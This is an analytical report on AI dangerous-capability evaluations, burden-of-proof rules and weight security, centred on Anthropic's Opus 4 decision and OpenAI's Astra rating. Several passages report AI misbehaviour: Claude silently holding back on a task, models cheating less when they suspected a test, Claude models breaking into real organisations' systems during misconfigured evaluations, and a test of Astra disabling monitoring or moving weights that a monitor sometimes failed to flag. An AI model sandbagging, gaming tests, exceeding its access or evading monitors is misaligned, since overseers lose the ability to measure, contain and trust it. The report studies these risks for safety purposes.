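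Models have already held back without saying so, though in a less sinister way. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but would not invent new ones, and Anthropic discovered this only three days later, when someone read the notebook. Mowshowitz found the reluctance understandable but thought Claude should have refused openly. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers could have mistaken this reluctance for inability.

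Besides reading a model's reasoning, testers can compare its scores across versions and related subjects. A model that excels at general virology but fails the dangerous questions deserves a closer look. Testers can also train the model briefly on correct solutions. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the ability already.

A model can sandbag more easily if it can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended investigating the problem more deeply.

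To check whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, testers can change the clues and run the same test again. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it coding tasks that invite cheating. It cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating. The version without this training behaved much the same either way.

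A model's awareness that it may be being tested makes tests of behaviour less reliable, but it affects tests of ability less. A model that suspects a test can choose to behave well, but the suspicion doesn't give it the skill to find a software flaw. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, awareness therefore matters mainly if the model also has a reason to do badly.

### Tests that have become too easy

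Once models score near the maximum on a test, it is saturated and can't measure further progress. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so it took newer tests to show how much better Mythos Preview was at developing attacks.

As models saturate its tests for automated AI research, Anthropic is relying increasingly on judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests, so Anthropic's case that the risk was very low rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective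 assessments than it would like.

By April, the old tests were nearly saturated. Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every research task in the set, according to hugobowne's summary of its system card (*Section 2*). On a task about making a program run faster on AI chips, it achieved a 399-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 had achieved 190-fold, less than the older Opus 4.5's 252-fold, so the task had not tracked overall ability closely even before saturation.

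In Anthropic's August 2026 report, the scores of 62.8% for Model 2 and 50.3% for Mythos 5 came from CoBench, a harder test in which the model has to find the root causes of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, and Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the rest. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

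Because of the filtering, these scores understate how much of the original work the models can do. If the easier problems had made up half the set and Model 2 had solved all of them, it would have scored about 81% overall. Mythos Preview was at a particular disadvantage because of the filtering, yet it still beat Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called the most capable model it had ever trained. That 4.5-point gap may be noise. If the set hypothetically had 100 problems, chance could easily produce a gap that size, and even Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 would not be conclusive.

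Other measures gave different estimates of the improvement. On Anthropic's index of general ability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of earlier models, or about a month of normal progress. Mowshowitz guessed that the index understated the model's ability, because Anthropic had built it for internal work.

Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low" because Model 2 was still well short of replacing its researchers and the pace of research had not doubled. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems, and Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic is most concerned about a runaway process far more extreme than a doubling, in which a single year would bring the equivalent of a thousandfold or greater increase in computing power.

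Confidence in the rating fell because the evidence for it had weakened. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic as saying that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The rating therefore depended more on Anthropic's estimate of its own speed, which is hard to make because nobody can observe how fast the company would move without AI. An error would matter for security because Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for a model past this threshold, and its own protections don't reach that level.

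A saturated test can still warn of danger, but it can't rule it out. In September, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. The test seemed saturated and used simulated people, so Anthropic called the result inconclusive. Developers can avoid this problem by building harder tests before the old ones saturate. On one of OpenAI's new hacking tests, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and its predecessor broke into only one, so there is still room to measure improvement in the next model.

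### A checklist for rule-outs

An unsatisfactory answer to any of these questions weakens the claim that a model is safely below a threshold, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

1. Did the testers use the finished model, or an earlier and perhaps weaker version?
2. Did they remove its refusals, or at least report the score with refusals counted as successes?
3. Did the model have the tools, time and further training that the relevant attacker could provide? A criminal gang and a state call for different tests.
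4. Has a human expert or another model solved the tasks under the same conditions? If nobody has, the test may be broken.
5. Did the developer choose the pass mark before it saw the score, and explain the choice?
6. How many independent attempts did the model make, and what is the highest success rate that the results still allow?
7. Is there a step that the attacker can't do without, that the model can't help with, and that no other tool makes easy? One such step can be enough for a rule-out, even if the model is excellent at everything else.
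8. If the model had underperformed on purpose, how likely is it that the testers would have noticed?
9. How far below the threshold is the model, and how much could it or its successor improve before the next round of tests?

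## Deciding when the results do not settle the matter

Evaluations of frontier models often end without a clear answer. The model does too well for the developer to say it is safely below a capability threshold, but there is no proof that the model has crossed it. The developer still has to secure the weights in the meantime, so it needs a way to choose a security level despite the uncertainty.

### The burden of proof

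A policy can require stronger security unless the developer rules out danger, or only once someone has demonstrated it. Suppose a small trial finds that a model triples novices' success at planning an attack, but the results are consistent with anything from no improvement to a tenfold one. The developer can't show whether the model is above or below the danger threshold, so it moves the weights from SL2 to SL3 if the policy requires ruling out danger, and keeps them at SL2 if the policy requires proof of danger.

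Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, required the company to rule out dangerous capabilities before keeping a model under the lower standard. The company had to identify the most likely routes to catastrophe and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed for them. It also had to show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't draw those skills out, and forecast how results might change before the next round of tests. If it fell short, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". According to a footnote, a model might stay in this position for a substantial period.

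The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to test. Under a proof-of-danger policy, a company that doesn't run an expensive uplift trial avoids finding evidence that would oblige it to spend more on security. A rule-out policy gives the company a reason to test, because missing evidence counts against it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed an uplift trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic.

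### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It had to decide whether either model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it couldn't rule this out for a model, its policy required the ASL-3 standard, which includes security measures to protect the model's weights against most non-state attackers.

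Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided in advance to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections, even if it had not established a need for them, because it wanted to have them ready in time and to start finding their flaws.

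The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
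|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, compared with the internet alone | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50 rules out danger, above 0.80 indicates it | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | The same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing virus DNA that gets past screening | One complete, workable design | None | None |
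| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three | None |

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the 2.8× threshold, so taken literally the result was acceptable. Anthropic judged it too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, which was reasonable given how imprecise the trial was. The scores for the Opus 4 and internet groups each had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of both margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3× or as high as 6.3×. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because the two scores would have to be off in opposite directions, but a trial this small can't reliably show which side of 2.8× a model is on.

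The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 scored above the danger threshold on one virology task, and Deloitte's experts found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. But the model did no better than older models on the weapons questions, and every plan in the uplift trial contained critical failures.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, criticised Anthropic for explaining so little about the trial. They pointed out that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model, however dangerous, could have reached the fivefold mark. Anthropic also gave an alternative danger mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg thought that the industry's existing tests gave no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build biological weapons. Yet they considered ASL-3 largely justified, because the tests suggested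 that the danger was plausible and couldn't rule it out.

Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Its uplift was only slightly above Sonnet 3.7's 1.53×, and Deloitte's experts found the two models similar. But the case for ASL-2 was weaker than these results suggest, because both of Sonnet 4's virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. The uplift trial provided some of that evaluation, but it used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model. Anthropic planned further tests and did not expect them to change the outcome. Under a stricter reading of the burden of proof, Anthropic could have put Sonnet 4 at ASL-3 as well.

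ASL-4 depended on whether a model would substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources, for example by designing a new weapon. Anthropic ruled this out for Opus 4 mainly because the model had hardly improved on Sonnet 3.7 in this area. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, a difference well within the margins of error. Anthropic treated this result as only weak evidence because nobody knew what score would indicate danger. Opus 4 was also clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tasks, and a specialist who spent two days with it thought it unlikely to give experts a worrying amount of help. Anthropic also ruled out the higher thresholds for automated research, partly because every researcher it surveyed agreed that Opus 4 couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job.

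Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and reported the best score that any version of each model had achieved. Its Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed the report independently. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision. The policy required them to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, before going ahead. Outside experts gave advice, but both decision-makers worked for the company that wanted to sell the models.

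Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution". Anthropic called the stricter safeguards for Opus 4 provisional and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it was below the threshold.

### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while the earlier o3 averaged 1.5. It still scored below the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. Seven specialists who tried a helpful-only version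 saw substantial potential for uplift, but also errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and that a series of minor improvements could carry a model across it without any one of them looking decisive.

Anthropic's policy obliged it to act when it couldn't rule out danger, whereas OpenAI described its precaution as a choice. OpenAI could therefore choose differently for later models, although it took the same precaution for GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without such safeguards. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a group that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, held the rating up as an example for other developers. The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* objected that OpenAI had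 not said whether the security controls for High models were in place. Without those controls, a precautionary rating would make the app safer but would not protect the weights.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic could not settle the question about Opus 4. In February 2026, it wrote that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on biology. The models passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

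Anthropic did not name the trial, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, describes one of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. But the people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

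The top of that range is just under the 2.8× that Anthropic had considered acceptable. Anthropic had set that threshold for written plans, but if it also applied to laboratory work, the trial would come close to a rule-out for the models of mid-2025. By the time the trial was published, however, Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6, which scored 0.91 on the second virology task, compared with 0.72 for Opus 4.

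Faster, computer-based studies, which don't test hands-on skill, suggested the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

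Meanwhile, the provisional measure had become routine. Anthropic now applied ASL-3 to any model whose general ability, as measured by automated tests, was similar to or greater than Opus 4's. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it was saving the expensive uplift trial for weaker models that might still qualify for ASL-2. It had not run the trial on Opus 4.6, so it reported Opus 4's result instead. This made financial sense, since a trial was unlikely to lower Opus 4.6's security level, but the models most likely to be dangerous therefore received less of the testing that could measure the danger.

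### A rule for deciding under doubt

A developer doesn't have to settle whether a model is dangerous before choosing a security level. It can compare what each level costs with the harm it would probably prevent, and choose the level *s* that makes this total as small as possible:

**p × q(s) × H + C(s)**

Here *p* is the chance that the model is above the threshold, *q(s)* is the chance that someone steals it at security level *s*, *H* is the expected harm if someone steals a dangerous model, and *C(s)* is the cost of security at that level.

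The figures in this example are invented and cover one year. A developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is above the threshold. Moving from SL2 to SL3 would cut the chance of theft from 10% to 2% and cost an extra $100 million. The theft of a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm.

- At SL2, the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.10 × $10 billion = $300 million.
- At SL3, it is 0.3 × 0.02 × $10 billion = $60 million.

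The upgrade to SL3 costs $100 million and prevents $240 million of expected harm, so the developer should choose SL3 even though the model is probably below the threshold. SL4 would not be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft to 0.5% but cost $500 million more than SL2, because the added security cost and remaining expected harm would total $515 million, compared with $160 million for SL3.

If the model were certainly dangerous, SL3 would prevent $800 million of expected harm. The upgrade is therefore worth its $100 million cost whenever *p* is above 100/800, or 12.5%. This cut-off expresses the burden of proof as a number. Upgrading only when the developer was 90% sure of the danger would make sense if SL3 cost $720 million. At $100 million, the developer should upgrade unless it can get *p* below 12.5%, which is much closer to requiring it to rule out the danger.

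The developer can also use the cut-off to decide which tests are worth running. Suppose a new test flags 70% of dangerous models, but also 40% of safe ones. If it doesn't flag this model, *p* falls from 30% to about 18%, and the developer should still upgrade. A flag would also lead to an upgrade, so the test can't change the decision. A test that flagged 90% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones could lower *p* to about 7%, and the developer could then stay at SL2.

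### What strains the rule

The harm is the hardest figure to estimate. Anthropic cites a United Nations forecast that the COVID-19 pandemic would cost the world nearly $8.5 trillion in lost output over two years, and other estimates are higher. But most thefts would not lead to a pandemic. The thief, or someone who got the model from the thief, would have to want to cause one and succeed. The table shows how much depends on the chance that a theft leads to a pandemic, assuming a pandemic does $10 trillion in damage and keeping the other figures from the example.

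| Chance that a stolen dangerous model leads to a pandemic | H | Expected harm prevented at p = 30% | SL3 pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $24 million | Never |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $240 million | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $2.4 billion | 1.25% |

A developer could spend a year narrowing down *p* and still not know whether to upgrade, because dangerous-capability evaluations don't measure the chance in the first column. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) deals with converting capability results into estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, risk rises much more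 slowly than uplift, but doubling even a small chance of a pandemic would still be very serious.

A second difficulty is that the company pays for the security, while other people would suffer most of the harm. If lawsuits and lost business made the company bear 5% of the $10 billion in harm, the upgrade would save it only $12 million, so spending $100 million would not make financial sense. The company would have to bear about 42% of the harm before the upgrade paid for itself. Perrigo pointed out in 2025 that companies faced no outside penalty for breaking their own safety policies, except damage to their reputations. California later introduced fines, but they are too small to change the calculation.

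Anthropic argues that its policy gives it an incentive to build protections quickly that it would otherwise lack. If the company can't release a model until the protections are ready, it loses customers when they are late. This works only as long as the company follows the policy and doesn't weaken it when a release is at stake.

The rule also ignores the time a security upgrade takes. If the upgrade in the example took nine months, it would protect the model for only the last quarter of the year and prevent $60 million of expected harm, less than the upgrade cost. The calculation would then favour not upgrading, for this model and perhaps for each one after it. A developer can avoid this by counting the benefit to later models and by starting the upgrade before it has a dangerous model, as Anthropic did after Sonnet 3.7.

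Waiting for better evidence also carries risk. Suppose a trial would reveal for certain whether the model in the example is dangerous. An immediate answer would be worth $70 million, because there is a 70% chance that it would save the developer a needless $100 million upgrade. But each month at SL2 instead of SL3 adds $20 million of expected harm, so waiting is worthwhile only if the trial takes less than three and a half months. Hong and colleagues' first participants started work in late June 2025, and the results, which came out in February 2026, were still far from certain.

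### The case against precaution

Adopting stronger security as a precaution costs money. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. For a hypothetical company with 2,000 staff who cost $500,000 each, that would be $50 million to $100 million a year, though it would employ some of those people anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be true of higher levels. A company that upgrades unnecessarily can also reverse the decision later, which it can't do after a theft. Precaution is therefore worth the money at ASL-3, but this doesn't show that a developer should build SL5 whenever it can't rule out the most extreme danger.

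**Precaution can slow useful research.** Filters that block dangerous biology questions also block some legitimate ones. Anthropic worried in February that extending its filters to everything relevant to new weapons could seriously harm the life sciences, and it wasn't sure the benefits to society would outweigh that harm. This is a stronger argument against strict deployment safeguards than against weight security. A vaccine researcher using the model isn't affected by a rule that two employees must approve access to the weights, although the company's own researchers are, and the stricter security levels would slow them considerably. A developer in doubt can still combine strong weight security with light filtering.

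**The public evidence is weak.** *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that policy should not rely on assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour, and called for better studies. Anthropic admitted that its own uncertainty made a poor case for asking other companies and governments to act. Other companies' security matters because, if a rival guards an equally capable model poorly, thieves can steal that one instead. But a company can protect its own weights without first convincing its rivals, and can run better studies after upgrading its security. Many of the experts the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted were confident that meaningful risk reduction was already possible despite the uncertainty.

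Another objection is that precaution can make the evaluations irrelevant. If the available tests can never rule out danger, every new model gets the stronger protections whatever its scores. Anthropic partly avoided this by keeping smaller models at ASL-2, but the differences between models were small. Claude Haiku 4.5, which stayed at ASL-2, scored 0.76 on the first virology task, not far below Opus 4's 0.83. A developer could guard against automatic upgrades by setting a date to review each one and naming the result that would reverse it. In May 2025, Anthropic said it might remove Opus 4's stronger protections, but not what result would be enough. By September 2026 it had concluded that its newest model could meaningfully help novices with known weapons, so the early upgrade had been good preparation, even if nobody ever establishes whether Opus 4 needed it.

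Developers also find it easier to be cautious when they can implement the next security level. Anthropic's February report assessed whether Opus 4.6 could help well-resourced teams create new weapons, a threshold for which Anthropic recommends roughly SL4. The results were mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on the creative biology questions, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs, and passed the upper mark on three of the six computational tasks. But in a trial with PhD-level experts, their virus protocols still averaged 5.6 critical failures, when 1.8 would have been enough to rule out the capability. Specialists found the model useful for speed and breadth but not consistently original. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold and called the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

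The expert trial is good evidence for that conclusion. But when the company was unsure about known weapons in May 2025, it chose more security, at a level it was ready to provide. When it was unsure about new weapons in February 2026, it decided against a higher level that it had not yet reached. A developer in this position has a strong incentive to find mixed results reassuring, so it should decide how it will treat them before it sees the scores.

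## Applying the security level during training and testing

A developer needs to apply the right security level while it is still training and testing a model, because a thief could take the weights at any time once they exist. By release day, when developers publish most of their evaluation results, the weights have existed for weeks or months.

### Why release is too late

During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Each checkpoint is a complete set of weights that someone could steal and run. A late checkpoint has most of the finished model's ability, and a thief with enough computing power could continue training it.

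Employees and AI agents also work with a new model before customers can. OpenAI used Astra internally before releasing it, and drew on that experience in designing the safeguards for customers. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, are never released to customers, so a rule that took effect only at release would never protect them.

Better security also takes longer to build than an evaluation takes to run. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to release it on June 1. It tests the model in late May, finds that the weights need SL3, and needs four months to upgrade from SL2. The release slips to October, and the weights are inadequately protected for seven months. If the developer had started the upgrade the previous November, SL3 would have been ready when training ended.

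### When to test and what a result can trigger

The policies that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* schedule tests during training, before release and after release. Early results give the developer time to put safeguards in place. Without that time, it may have little choice but to hold the model back.

| When | What the developer can learn | What the result can trigger |
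|---|---|---|
| Before training | Where recent trends point | Work on the next security level |
| During training | How capable the latest checkpoint is | Stronger protection for checkpoints, or a pause in training |
| Before internal use | What the model can do with tools, and how it behaves | Limits on staff access and on the model's permissions |
| Before release | What the finished model can do without its refusals | A higher security level, a delay or a restricted release |
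| After release | What new tools and techniques add | A higher security level, or tighter limits on customers |

A rough forecast can still be useful. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports the company's scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system. The scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% with a newer model that November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cyberattack. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, so the forecast gave it at most three months to prepare.

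The same exercises would have been poorly suited to testing for the Critical threshold, because a score of 76% leaves little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI has since retired the exercises because its models had saturated them.

Testing a checkpoint gives firmer evidence than a forecast, but the model will usually improve with further training. If a checkpoint falls just short of a threshold, the developer should protect the next one as though it had crossed the threshold. Otherwise the first dangerous checkpoint will stay at the old security level until the developer tests it.

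Before internal use, the developer also has to test how the model behaves, because employees will give it access to code and company systems. OpenAI now has alignment evaluations that can block internal use of a model like Astra. A model that passes then goes through a period of restricted use before most staff can use it as a coding agent.

### Break-ins during evaluations

An evaluation can cause harm if the model is more capable than the testers expected. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

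In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which left out some that also involved internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million, including transcripts from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. This result is reassuring, but a developer that monitored its tests as they ran would not have to search for break-ins months later.

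Dangerous-capability evaluations leave a developer more exposed than ordinary use does. To measure what a thief could do, testers remove the model's refusals and filters. The remaining protection is containment, meaning limits on what a running model can reach and monitoring that can stop it. Anthropic's models were running without the usual cyber safeguards for this reason. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

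The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to underestimating what the model could do. Developers run these tests because they don't know how capable a model is, so containment chosen to match its expected ability will be too weak whenever the model turns out better than expected. It is safer to prepare for the highest score that the test could plausibly produce. For example, a test of whether a model can break into well-defended systems should run in an environment that can contain a model with that ability.

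The right protection also depends on the ability being tested. Hacking tests need strong isolation because the model may attack whatever it can reach. In a biology test, the dangerous product may be a written protocol, so the developer has to restrict who can read the transcripts. A model that can automate AI research might use the company's own computers to train or run further models, so it is important to track its use of computing power.

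Isolation won't always be possible, because some tests need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from the one at the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In such a test, someone has to watch the model as it works and be able to stop it. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* that Anthropic had added real-time monitoring, as well as stronger test environments and stricter controls on training.

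### OpenAI's decision on Astra

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It reviewed each project before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The pause affected some of Astra's training, although Astra played no part in the break-in.

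In early August, a few days of evaluations raised the separate concern that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule this out, and announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Without waiting for a firmer result, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also told the White House it planned to delay the release. That week, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that OpenAI had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

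On August 18, OpenAI reported that some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements but that a significant number of projects were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first and had put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

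OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. It rated Astra Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own tests and in those by the security company Irregular.

| Evaluation | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Break into software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
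| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra's perfect score on known browser flaws is weak support for a Critical rating, because the score may partly reflect memorization. The rating depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them.

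OpenAI's expert-led tests, in which Astra worked without hints, are more relevant. Besides breaking into a browser, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours it had a working attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

There was also evidence against the rating. A browser and an operating system are only two targets, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have argued that this fell short of "many" systems and kept Astra at High. It chose the stricter reading, which was sensible because wrongly keeping Astra at High could have left a very capable hacking model under weaker protection.

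Besides using the Sandbox Bench results for the rating, OpenAI learned from them where to strengthen its own defences against Astra. The targets included the kinds of programs that enforce a test environment's boundaries. Astra broke into four of the five runtimes (the software in which other programs run), five of the 14 programs for reading files and one of the three that filter outgoing traffic. OpenAI has further barriers around this layer.

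### Weight security, containment and deployment safeguards

The rating led OpenAI to strengthen three kinds of protection, which do different things about theft.

| Kind of protection | OpenAI's controls for Astra | Effect on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Encrypted checkpoints, tighter access to them, controls to detect and stop weights leaving | Makes the weights harder to steal |
| Containment | Isolated test environments, restricted networks, monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions, alignment tests before internal use | Hinders a model that tries to take the weights, and blocks some routes a human intruder might use |
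| Deployment safeguards | Stronger refusals, filters, account restrictions, limited access to advanced hacking help | Does little to stop theft, and a thief can remove or avoid it |

Encryption makes a copied checkpoint useless to a thief who doesn't also have the key. It offers less protection while the model is running, because the chips ordinarily need the decrypted weights. An intruder who reaches those machines, or an employee who administers them, may be able to read the decrypted weights. RAND's SL4 calls for confidential computing to protect the weights during use.

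OpenAI did not say which attackers Astra's weights could withstand. Foreign intelligence services would have good reason to steal a model that finds unknown flaws by itself, which suggests that Astra needs SL4. The measures OpenAI described publicly would be appropriate at SL4, but similar ones also belong at lower levels, so they don't show that OpenAI has reached SL4.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine what the model wrote and did. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the highest-priority alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

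A one-hour response time protects the weights adequately only if the speed at which data can leave is strictly limited. At a megabyte per second, a model could send out 3.6 gigabytes in an hour, which is less than 0.5% of a terabyte. At a gigabyte per second, it could send out 3.6 terabytes, which might be the whole model.

OpenAI has since shortened the last step. In November it set out its protections for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Someone still has to notice a problem before giving that order.

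In one test, OpenAI gave Astra ordinary programming work in a replica of the company's systems and told it to carry out a hidden task as well, such as switching off monitoring or transferring protected weights. A specialised monitor caught nearly every attempt when it could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes gave the attempt too low a priority to page the security team. The test shows that this system could fail to alert the team if a model tried to take its own weights, but not that Astra would try, because it was following instructions.

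OpenAI estimated on August 18 that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored, with large differences between projects. For a run that needs 10,000 chips to produce the model's output, that would mean about 2,000 more. The estimate covers only monitoring, not the engineering work, the delayed research or the encryption of the weights.

Part of OpenAI's automated search for ways around Astra's deployment safeguards used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, or more than eight days on 1,000 of them. OpenAI also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

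### Did the threshold change anything?

OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it first rated a model Critical, and released that model two days after the rating. This timing makes the threshold look as if it had no practical effect. OpenAI also wrote its requirements for a Critical model during the weeks when they were holding up its own research, and then judged for itself that it had met them.

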